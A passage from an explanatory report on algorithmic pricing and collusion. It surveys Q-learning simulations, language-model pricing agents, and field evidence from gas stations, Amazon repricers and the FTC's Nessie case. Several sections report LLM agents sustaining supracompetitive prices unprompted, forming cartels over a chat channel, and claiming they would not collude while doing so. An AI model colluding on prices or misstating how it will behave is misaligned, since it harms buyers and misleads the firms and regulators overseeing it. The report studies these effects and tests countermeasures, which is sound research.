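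Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2020, calling the time scale an open issue. They noted that profits start to rise long before a session settles, and that firms could train their programs in advance with a few seconds of computing. To test whether such training would carry over, they paired settled programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. Den Boer and colleagues reply that this is still too slow, and that a firm cannot learn what its customers want by training in isolation.

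Faster methods may weaken the objection. Q-learning treats neighbouring prices as unrelated, so what it learns about a price of 1.78 doesn't change its estimate for 1.82. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* studies actor-critic algorithms, which estimate smooth functions and so can apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. In some runs, but not reliably, these algorithms reached collusive prices much faster than Calvano and colleagues' programs.

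### Looking like punishment

Den Boer and colleagues also question whether the response to a forced price cut is evidence of collusion. In their example from the two-price market, both firms charge the high price unless firm 1 has just undercut firm 2. If a researcher forces firm 1 to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one, so firm 1 appears to have been punished. But firm 2 could earn 0.368 a round instead of 0.338 by always charging the low price, because firm 1 would not respond. The high price lasts only because firm 2 is missing this opportunity.

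In their own simulations, many high prices had no effective threat of punishment behind them. Of 1,000 sessions with two possible prices, 41 percent settled on a strategy called win-stay lose-shift, in which each firm charges the high price if both charged the same price in the previous round, and the low price otherwise. This strategy punishes a price cut for one round and then returns to the high price. Both firms charged the high price about three-quarters of the time, but in 53 percent of sessions at least one firm could have done better against the other's final strategy.

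At least part of the earlier result stands, because Calvano and colleagues did not rely on forced cuts alone. In half of their sessions, each program was making its best reply at prices well above the competitive benchmark. Undercutting would have paid in the short run, so only the rival's later reaction can have made it unprofitable. The evidence for tacit collusion is strong in those sessions and weaker in the other half, although the programs there lost very little profit by not making their best reply.

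### Why would both firms use the same program?

In the main experiment, both firms run the same program with the same settings and price list, and start at the same time. Den Boer and colleagues tested what happens if one firm switches to Exp3, a standard no-regret algorithm that keeps no record of the rival's prices. The table shows the profit gain over the whole stream of discounted profits when δ is 0.9999.

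| Firm's program | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever program its rival uses, but both firms earn less if both switch to it. The owners who paid their managers to chase sales were in the same position. When δ is 0.95, the choice of program makes almost no difference because neither program has time to learn much.

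The final version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that this much synchronization suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. It finds no reason yet for competition agencies to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that implement a cartel or are designed to collude. *Management Science* published the paper online in June 2026, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026).

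Rivals could also end up with the same program without agreeing to, by buying it from the same vendor. High prices may not require identical programs. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, derive conditions under which one firm prefers a learning program while its rival prefers a simple rule. They find that simple rules can raise prices with up to five sellers, where learning programs on their own typically fail to collude. But when products are close substitutes, a learning program and a simple rule can fall into cycles of aggressive undercutting.

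### High prices from the way programs learn

Other researchers have changed the learning rule and kept profit as the goal. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. Den Boer and colleagues report that the second kind of program charged competitive prices instead of supracompetitive ones.

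The two-price market suggests why. When both firms charge 1.93, a program that updates one cell records only its own profit of 0.338. A program that also considers the alternative calculates that charging 1.47 would have earned 0.368. When the rival charges 1.47, charging 1.47 earns 0.223 and charging 1.93 earns 0.118. The lower price earns more in both cases, so a program that considers only the current round will learn to charge it. But as with no-regret learning, a real shop often lacks the information for this comparison.

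Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggest that some seemingly collusive prices arise because the programs explore too little. A program that has rarely tried undercutting may not have learned that it is profitable. Den Boer and colleagues report that later work by Abada, Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov found that more sophisticated programs tended to defect to competitive prices. An older simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which firms chose quantities, also points to mistakes as an explanation. Calvano and colleagues note that programs in it that had no memory and placed no weight on the future restricted output even more than those that could have punished a rival.

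Banchio and Mantegazza describe another route, called spontaneous coupling, in which two programs' estimates rise and fall together. Suppose the programs in the two-price market have no memory and keep only one estimate per price. While both charge 1.47, they earn little and their estimates for 1.47 fall. If each still has a higher estimate for 1.93 from an earlier period, both soon switch to 1.93 and earn more. Eventually one charges 1.47 again and profits from it, the other loses sales and follows, and the cycle can repeat. Neither program is punishing the other, because neither stores the other's past prices.

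*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) simulates two programs that each update their price on their own random clock, and varies the probability that both update at the same moment. Q-learning programs colluded more when they updated together more often. Programs without memory settled less easily on mutually profitable prices when their updates were out of step.

### Programs against people

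High prices set by programs would matter less if people charged just as much in the same market, so Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared the two. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Werner takes 1 as the competitive price, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 4.

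Werner recruited 313 people, some of whom set prices while others only received the profits a program earned. Play in each market consisted of three games against changing opponents, for 53 rounds in total. The programs had finished learning before the games began.

| Sellers | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
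| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

Programs were clearly more collusive than people in markets with two sellers, but with three sellers the difference disappeared as people gained experience. By the third game, groups of three people charged 2.40 on average, statistically indistinguishable from the programs' 2.26. Adding one program to a market with two people lowered prices, because the two people usually failed to coordinate on a response to it.

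The programs that faced people used win-stay lose-shift, which a person can exploit in a three-firm market. Someone who always charges 4 alongside two such programs earns 80 a round. Someone who charges 3 whenever the programs return to 4 captures all 60 customers and earns 180, then earns 20 in the round of punishment, for an average of 100. Against a single program, the same strategy averages 105, less than the 120 from cooperating. Werner estimates that 29 percent of people tried it in each kind of market, so some people in the two-firm market earned less than they would have by cooperating.

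The comparison favours the programs in one respect, because Werner chose their settings from 10,000 combinations for profitability and robustness. Over the full range of settings, 53 percent of three-firm programs learned to charge the competitive price. With the chosen two-firm settings, programs still set half their prices at random after about 69 million rounds. The programs ended up better at sustaining high prices, but people learned far faster, reaching an average price of 2.84 in the two-firm market within 53 rounds.

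Some firms use methods related to those in the simulations. Werner cites a pricing system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that uses a form of Q-learning, and a finding that 27 percent of third-party pricing tools for sellers on platforms such as Amazon are marketed as self-learning. Such marketing does not establish that the tools learn in the same way as the simulated algorithms.

### One objective, many prices

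The instruction to maximize profit did not determine the price in these simulations. Whoever configured the programs also influenced it, through choices that would look like technical details to most owners. Calvano and colleagues changed several of them one at a time:

| Setting | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.85 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Price list extended down to just below cost | above 0.60 |
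| Very high starting estimates, no random prices | close to 1 |

In the main experiment, sessions with identical settings ended at different prices because their random draws differed. Among sessions in which both firms ended on the same constant price, that price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97. An owner who knew both the goal and the code could have predicted that prices would probably be high, but not which price customers would pay.

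People could still have changed the result by choosing another learning rule or price list. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* suggests adding random noise to the times at which programs update. A firm that earns more from high prices has little reason to add it, but a regulator might. Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities could demand suspect programs and test them in a copy of the market, which was never possible with human managers. The authorities would also need the rivals' programs, as they would when checking for regret.

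## Experiments with language models as pricing agents

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, replies to text with text. To use one as a pricing agent, a firm describes its product and goal in ordinary sentences, lists recent prices and sales, and asks for the next price. The firm doesn't have to choose a learning rate or run a long training period, because the developer has already trained the model on a vast amount of text. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, while most experiments with language models last a few hundred.

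Because the goal is now written as text, researchers can change a few words of it, keep everything else the same and see how much prices move.

### Two wordings of one goal

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models as pricing agents in Calvano and colleagues' duopoly, where the unit cost is 1, the competitive price is 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 1.93. In two-thirds of the runs, they multiplied all prices by 3.2 or 10, in case a model treats a $2 product differently from a $20 one. The figures below are converted back to the original scale.

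A run lasts 300 rounds. In each round, a firm's agent receives the unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, both firms' prices for up to the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. It never receives the demand formula. The model keeps no memory between rounds, so the agent writes its plans and its insights into two files, which become part of its next prompt. The agents can communicate only through their prices. The instructions don't mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor is also a program.

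Fish and colleagues compared two instructions. Both make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The profit wording adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting wording instead allows risky or aggressive experiments and includes the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

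The researchers ran each wording 21 times on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in December 2023 and January 2024. Of the five models they had tried, only GPT-4 reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. Prices over the last 50 rounds were above the competitive benchmark with both wordings. With the undercutting wording, prices averaged 1.69 and the profit gain was 0.55. Prices were substantially higher with the profit wording, sometimes above the joint-profit price, and the two firms together earned almost as much as a perfect cartel.

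The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales, they answered yes in all 20 trials with either wording. The reminder seems to have changed which considerations the agents acted on.

The wording of the instructions mattered even more in an auction. Two GPT-4 agents bid for an item that both valued equally, and the winner paid its own bid. Both versions of the instructions set long-run profit as the goal. One also reminded the agents that lower bids lead to lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often. The agents earned on average 11.5 percent of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6 percent with the second.

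Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting wording to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, which should have made collusion harder to sustain. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans even mentioned price wars more often. They speculate that any mention of the future, even to play it down, made it more prominent.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment, using the profit wording, on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, well above the competitive price, but the profit gain was only 0.43, which means the firms collected less than half of the extra profit available to them. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every round, the gain would have been 0.89, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, firms or rounds.

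In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested both wordings on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model from a Chinese developer. With the profit wording, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was also above it. With the undercutting wording, only 29 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average was below it. Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann also found prices above competitive levels in their duopoly simulations, according to the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*.

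### Plans to avoid price wars

Researchers can read the agents' written plans for evidence that a Q-learning table does not provide. Fish and colleagues split the GPT-4 agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60 percent of the 221 came from agents prompted with the profit wording.

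To test whether an agent's written plans influence its prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and asked it for a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the new price was 0.039 higher on average than the original. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. They erased the insights in both cases, so the prices must have moved in opposite directions because of what the plans said.

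However, the effect is small. The competitive and joint-profit prices are 0.45 apart, and a sentence about price wars moved the price by less than a tenth of that gap, at least in the next round. Fish and colleagues claim only that concern about price wars is part of the explanation.

Fish and colleagues also measured how the agents responded to each other. With the profit wording, a price cut of 0.10 by one firm was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next round, and the response faded over several rounds. With the undercutting wording, the response was about a fifth as large. They consider this consistent with a scheme of reward and punishment, but it is also consistent with ordinary competition. In this market, a firm that cared only about the current round would answer a cut of 0.10 with a cut of about 0.04 if prices were near the competitive benchmark. The agents responded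 less than that. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would test for punishment more directly.

### Patience and information

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether high prices survive when the two firms differ. Each agent's instructions included a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a myopic one that should care only about the current round. In another version, both agents were patient, but one could not see its rival's past prices. The market was again the one used by Calvano and colleagues.

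They ran each combination ten times with an open model based on DeepSeek-R1, and five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Each run ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the firms' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds. The profit gains in the table are what the firms would earn if both charged the average price.

| Sellers | DeepSeek: price | DeepSeek: profit gain | GPT-5-mini: price | GPT-5-mini: profit gain |
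|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Two patient, one without rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0 | 1.05 | −1.75 |

The DeepSeek agents behaved roughly as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. Two patient agents kept prices 22 percent above the competitive benchmark, two myopic agents priced competitively, and prices fell in between when a patient agent faced a myopic one. The instruction about how to value future profit mattered here, although it had made no difference to Fish and colleagues' agents. One likely reason is that a discount factor of 0 gives future profit no weight, whereas Fish and colleagues' instruction ranked early profit above late profit without specifying by how much.

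Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience themselves disrupt coordination, but their figures don't quite support this. The mixed pair raised prices by 10 percent, about the average of the 22 percent for two patient agents and zero for two myopic ones. Replacing a patient agent with a myopic one lowered the price, but the mixed pair was no more competitive than that average. The experiment on information can't show whether differences in information themselves disrupt coordination, because it did not include a pair in which neither agent could see its rival's prices.

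With GPT-5-mini, prices moved in the same direction but profits did not. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the price that maximizes joint profit, and so many customers left that the firms gained little. Pairing a patient agent with a myopic one lowered the price to 2.00, which left buyers better off and would have raised the firms' profit close to that of a perfect cartel. Keppo and colleagues describe this as weaker collusion because they judge it by price.

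Two GPT-5-mini agents told to maximize current profit made the opposite error and charged barely more than cost. Either could have more than tripled its profit in a round by raising its own price to about 1.33.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient DeepSeek sellers. They compared every result with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, although the competitive price falls as firms join the market. The table gives the benchmarks for each number of sellers, calculated with the same demand formula.

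| Number of sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 |

Three sellers ended up at 2.00, exactly the price a cartel would choose, though this may be partly coincidence because 2.00 is also a round number. Five sellers never settled on a price within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues report that the five sellers' prices were only 3 percent above the competitive level, but the increase is about 15 percent when measured against the right benchmark. Even that figure may be too low, because it uses the lowest of the five prices in the last round. Adding sellers still made high prices harder to sustain, but by less than the original figures suggest.

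### Markets that mix models

Competing firms may well buy their software from different vendors, who build on different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) therefore ran a four-firm version of the same market with the cheapest current models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. All received the same instruction to maximize long-run profit, and all could see the last 20 rounds of prices and their own short notes. Lee set reasoning, the text a model can generate for itself before answering, to the lowest level available.

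Lee tested four markets in which all four firms used the same model, six in which two firms used one model and two used another, and one in which each firm used a different model. Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds. In the single-model markets, the profit gain was 0.79 with Claude, 0.72 with Gemini and 0.24 with DeepSeek. With GPT the firms gained nothing, although prices drifted above the level that maximizes joint profit and never settled. If all four firms charged about 2.71, roughly twice the competitive price, profits would fall back to the competitive level. GPT-5-mini also overshot in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, so overshooting may be common among the smaller GPT-5 models.

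Mixing models did not generally lower profits. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than expected from how their member models behaved in single-model markets, and markets with Claude were less collusive than expected. Gemini opened and settled at the highest price, while Claude opened lower and cut its price as its rivals cut theirs. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Prices never settled in any market where two of the four firms used GPT.

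Lee seems to disagree with Keppo and colleagues about whether variety protects buyers, but much of the difference comes from what they compare. Keppo and colleagues compare a mixed pair with the most collusive pair, while Lee compares a mixed market with the average of the markets it combines. By Lee's standard, differences in patience barely affected the DeepSeek prices. Keppo and colleagues also found that, by their own standard, mixing model sizes barely changed prices. A DeepSeek agent with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion settled at 1.78, only slightly below the price set by two of the larger agents.

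Pairing a language model with a trained Q-learning program came closer to restoring competition. The two prices never settled. At the end, the lower price averaged 1.51 if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning, whereas two patient language models had reached 1.80.

In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini raised the price, but DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept its price high while its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded only about one time in five when a rival undercut it again. Economists call this pattern price leadership when it occurs in human markets.

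Fish and colleagues found something similar when one firm used the profit wording and the other the undercutting wording. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the undercutting wording charged less than the other and earned more. The firm whose agent does most to raise prices may therefore gain least from the higher prices, which would give it a reason to change the instruction or the model.

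### How the model sees the market

In Lee's experiment every agent saw the market in the same format, so the results could differ only because of the models. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) changed the format instead in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Competition in their main market is harsher than usual because the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes all the customers. This should push the price almost down to cost.

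In one set-up, which follows Fish and colleagues, the agent sees the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and sets a single price in every round. Two such agents kept prices high even in this market. In another set-up, the agent sees a summary of how profitable its own prices have been and assigns a probability to each possible price only once every 25 rounds. A simple program then draws the prices from those probabilities. Two of these agents drove prices down towards the competitive level.

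Bichler and colleagues attribute the difference to the behaviour each format makes easy. An agent that is shown its rival's prices each round can detect that both are charging the same high price and keep charging it. An agent that is shown only a summary of its own profits often sells nothing at high prices, so it shifts probability to lower ones. They could reproduce this second behaviour with a simple search program that gives more weight to recently profitable prices and seldom tries higher ones. But the formats differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters most.

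When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full record with one that could not see its rival's prices, a third pattern sometimes appeared. The first agent set a very high price, and the second learned to charge somewhat less and take the customers. Occasionally the first agent briefly cut its price to win them back, then raised it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest. Prices never settled, but both firms could keep theirs above cost.

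A firm might well choose the summary format to save money, since it needs one answer from the model every 25 rounds instead of one every round. Its owner could lower the market price this way without having thought about competition. Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model, while Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit of the model and its instructions would miss part of the cause. These conclusions are compatible because each study held constant what the other varied.

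### Telling agents not to collude

Adding a sentence to an agent's prompt might lower prices as well as raise them. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. At that price each firm earns about a tenth of what it would earn under competition, so an owner who saw the accounts would probably remove the instruction. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and that authorities may be unable to verify it.

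Garra found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Reducing the agents' profits by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging worked better. Prices with the profit wording fell close to the competitive benchmark, and the difference between the two wordings was no longer statistically significant. Letting another seller enter at random had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the benchmark for that market.

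In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that a written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. In their market, two firms choose how much of several products to supply, and they can collude by dividing the products between them. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, in same-model and mixed pairs. Half of the 90 runs without any rules ended in severe collusion.

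A public rulebook with automatic penalties reduced that share to 5.6 percent. The rulebook lists what firms may do, what happens if they break the rules and how they can return to good standing. A separate program checks market results against the rulebook and imposes the penalties, but never changes the quantities the agents choose.

The same kind of instruction may have worked so well for Keppo and colleagues and so poorly for Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues because the models, the markets and the wording of the prohibitions differed. It may also be easier to recognize a high price as collusive than a decision to supply less of one product, because an agent has an innocent reason to leave a product to a rival with lower costs. Both experiments that changed the agents' incentives lowered prices or collusion. This fits the idea that penalties are more dependable than prohibitions, but no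 one has tested all of these measures on the same models in the same market.

Asking the model how it will behave is no substitute for such measures. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the response was that it would not. A seller who believed this in good faith could still end up charging a supracompetitive price.

In all of these experiments, agents were barred from talking to one another. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which agents had an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to form cartels and set minimum prices. Nobody had told them to collude, but their instructions reduced their role to executing trades for maximum profit. This was explicit collusion, which is easier to detect than matching prices without communicating because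 it leaves messages behind.

### From simulated markets to real firms

Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, Lee, and Garra all used the same demand formula with the same numbers, so their findings that language models can keep prices high are less independent than they look. Prices did stay high when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and a difference in product quality. But in all four studies customers don't search, form habits or complain, and only Garra let a new competitor enter. The markets normally had at most five sellers.

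The models may also have been trained on published research and court cases about pricing, and Fish and colleagues raise the possibility that this material has influenced the models' behavior. If so, each new paper on the subject could strengthen the effect it describes.

The runs were short compared with those of Q-learning, so Den Boer and colleagues' objection that Q-learning programs take too long to reach high prices is much weaker here. Still, 300 rounds at one price a day would take about ten months, which is not short in the life of a business. It is unclear whether the high prices would last. Keppo and colleagues could not have seen a later breakdown in many of their runs because they ended those runs once prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds.

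Evidence from real firms is thin. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI, a category that includes language models. Keppo and colleagues add that Delta uses such a tool for some of its domestic fares, and that Anthropic let its Claude model set prices in a small shop in an experiment called Project Vend. They consider these uses too recent to provide public data on any scale. The airlines' use of these tools does not show that a language model sets fares on its own, or that fares have risen as a result.

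Bichler and colleagues describe commercial software in which an agent prepares a price change and an operator approves it. The experiments leave out this approval step. An operator could reject a price of 2.31 in the GPT-5-mini market, but to do so on business grounds, they would have to know that a lower price would earn more.

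## Field data from gas stations, online shops, apartments and hotels

Researchers who simulate a market choose which program each firm uses. Real firms seldom announce when they start using pricing software, and they rarely publish its code. To learn whether software raised prices, an economist must first find out which firms used it, then estimate what they would have charged without it. Even a reliable estimate doesn't show why prices changed, because software can weaken competition but can also help a firm notice sooner that demand has risen.

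### German gas stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied gas stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption by testing each station's price record for structural breaks, which are abrupt changes in pricing behaviour. Most breaks came around the time the software spread.

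A station might adopt software because its margins are already changing, which would make a before-and-after comparison misleading. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. Headquarters decides for many stations at once, so conditions at any one station are unlikely to drive the decision.

Assad and colleagues measured the margin, the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost of fuel. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In the 2020 working-paper version, they found no change in duopolies where one station adopted and a 28 percent increase where both did. A 28 percent increase in the margin raises the retail price by a much smaller percentage. If a station's margin is 8 cents on a litre that sells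 for €1.40, the increase adds about 2 cents, or 1.6 percent of the price.

Better demand forecasts would not easily explain this pattern. A station without competitors can also profit from knowing when drivers will pay more, yet margins at such stations did not rise. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the same researchers, conclude that the software may have weakened competition.

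Brown and MacKay's simplest model doesn't fit the German pattern either, because it predicts higher prices when only one firm has fast software, not when both do. The pattern could arise if the programs had learned to punish price cuts, if both followed rules that match most of a rival's price change, or if each had misestimated demand because the two stations' prices moved together. Margins alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

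The main threat to the estimate is that a structural break may have a cause other than adoption. If a brand's headquarters took over pricing from its station managers in 2017, for example, the test could count this as adoption. Using headquarters' decisions as the predictor would not remove the error, because the change would have come from headquarters too. But a brand-wide policy should also have affected stations without local competitors, and its effect would not obviously depend on whether a nearby rival had changed its own pricing.

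If the finding is right, a brand could not have predicted from its own experience alone how adopting the software would affect its margins. Adopting it had no measurable effect in one duopoly and raised margins in another, depending on what the rival station did.

### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff had better information about who used software because his Amazon data showed when a seller switched on a repricer, a program that automatically changes prices in response to competitors. Amazon lists all sellers of the same product on one page and gives one of them the Buy Box, the panel with the purchase button. Winning it depends heavily on price. Musolff estimates that if a rival cuts its price by 1 percent, a seller loses more than half of the demand that comes through the Buy Box.

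The table compares each of 27,314 offers after its seller switched on a repricer with the same offer shortly before. The comparison adjusts for changes over time that affected all offers.

| Days since activation | Seller's own price | Lowest price for the product | Seller's share of time in the Buy Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9% | +0.1% | +5.7 points |
| 5 | −8.8% | −1.5% | +9.9 points |
| 15 | −11.9% | −4.5% | +11.3 points |
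| 30 | −13.7% | −6.3% | +9.5 points |
| 60 | −15.4% | −9.2% | +9.1 points |

On the first day, the seller cut its price towards the lowest price on the page, which stayed the same. Over the next two months, the lowest price also fell, presumably because rivals responded. Musolff estimates that, overall, the seller's price fell by 16.9 percent and the market price by 9.7 percent.

Sellers chose when to activate the repricer, so something else might have lowered prices at the same time. Prices were almost flat in the days before activation, which makes this less likely. It is less clear whether the sellers gained. Musolff could observe sales and costs for only 4,035 offers, and sales and profits on these seem to have declined after activation. He warns that these offers are not representative, since sellers who report their costs to a repricing company are probably more sophisticated than most.

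Two sellers who keep undercutting each other drive the price down to cost. To avoid this, repricing companies offer a feature that Musolff calls resetting, which regularly raises the seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. A tool from the company Informed returns the price to its maximum during the hours with the fewest sales, "in order to help drive prices up". SellerSnap's "Yo-Yo" rule, in the company's example, raises the price to the maximum for 20 minutes every three hours.

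Resetting works because a program that always undercuts its rival follows the rival's price up as well as down. Suppose cost is zero and 20 − p units sell at a price of p. A monopolist would charge 10 and earn 100. If one seller always undercuts by a small amount and the other resets to 14 whenever the price reaches 6, the undercutter jumps to just below 14 and prices start falling again. The average price is 10, the same as the monopolist's. The sellers' combined profit is 84 at both ends of the cycle and averages about 95, ignoring the time lost in resetting.

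Musolff shows that the average price in such a cycle equals the monopoly price if profit falls equally as the price moves above or below the monopoly price. The resetting seller chooses the top and bottom of the cycle so that profit is the same at both. If it let the price fall further, it would spend more time at low profits, and if it reset sooner, it would lose sales to resets more often. In his model, the cycle requires one resetting seller and one undercutter, because two of either kind push the price down to cost.

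Resetting also raised prices in the data. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. The Buy Box price was about 3 percent higher after 30 days and 8 percent higher after 90. The effect was weaker in more crowded markets. This may be because, as in the model, when several sellers undercut, they keep reacting to one another's low prices and don't follow the one that resets.

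Part of the increase may reflect an earlier trend, since the lowest prices had already risen about 2 percent in the two months before sellers activated resetting. That trend is too slow to explain an 8 percent increase in three months, unless it happened to accelerate when resetting began.

Cycles were still rare, although Musolff used a deliberately strict definition, which required at least four cycles in a row with at least seven price cuts in each. Exactly one offer for a product met this definition about 1.5 percent of the time. Musolff expects cycling and prices to rise significantly if sellers continue to choose among the same tools. But his model implies a limit to this rise. If half of the sellers undercut, half reset and they meet in random pairs, only half of the pairs would cycle, and the average price would be halfway between cost and the monopoly price.

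A seller who turns on resetting to raise prices intends the higher price and foresees how it will come about. The owner of the undercutting rival may not intend higher prices. That owner asked only to be the cheapest seller, as profnath's owner presumably did in the fly book case, but still earns more because of the other seller's resets.

Such forecasts depend partly on how common each kind of program is across the industry. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) documents repricing products that range from fixed rules to self-learning programs. A catalogue of products shows what sellers can buy, but not how many use each product or check its prices before they go live.

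Software may also lower Amazon prices beyond the first months of undercutting. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) examines sellers whose algorithms handle both pricing and advertising. Zhao's slides on the study report evidence from Amazon that algorithmic pricing can benefit consumers who consider only a few products. When shoppers compare more products, prices rise, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. One possible reason is that sellers need advertising most when shoppers look at few products. If their algorithms stop outbidding each other for advertising space, sellers save money and can charge less.

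Zhao and Berman had no direct record of which sellers used algorithms, so they inferred it from how closely prices moved together. This measure is weaker than Musolff's because sellers with the same supplier may change their prices together whenever the supplier does, even if they set every price by hand.

### Project Nessie

In an antitrust lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon used a secret algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to find products for which other online stores would follow its price increases. According to the complaint, Amazon began testing in 2010 whether other retailers tracked its prices (Insurance Journal, 2023). It then allegedly raised the prices of products that competitors were likely to track. The FTC says Amazon kept the higher prices once competitors had followed, and made more than $1 billion in excess profit (Fortune, 2023).

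Such predictions are valuable because a firm whose rival matches its prices in effect chooses the price for both, as in the duopoly. The firm can do this by raising the price of a product and reversing the increase if the rival doesn't follow, without communicating with the rival or knowing how its software works.

Amazon allegedly deployed its pricing software Nessie in 2014 and switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, according to KERO's *FTC says Amazon used an algorithm to raise prices on other sites*. Shoppers viewed Nessie-priced items more than 400 million times in 2018 alone. If these claims are true, people at Amazon could do more than set the software's goal. They could also foresee how other firms would respond and stop the process, as they apparently did several times.

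Amazon's spokesperson Tim Doyle said that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. He said the tool was meant to prevent the unsustainably low prices that sometimes resulted when Amazon matched competitors. It ran for a few years on a subset of products, he said, but did not work as intended and had been scrapped several years earlier. Fortune reported that the FTC said in its complaint that Amazon described the tool as "currently paused" and considered experiments in 2020 and 2021 to improve it.

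The two accounts disagree about Nessie's purpose and success, but both imply Amazon knew that its prices and its competitors' prices could push each other to levels no single firm had chosen. A downward spiral of price matching would be the reverse of the fly book case, and a firm that noticed one would have a legitimate reason to intervene. The FTC alleges that Amazon exploited the matching to raise prices. Establishing which account is right would require records of the products Amazon chose and of prices before, during and after Nessie's use.

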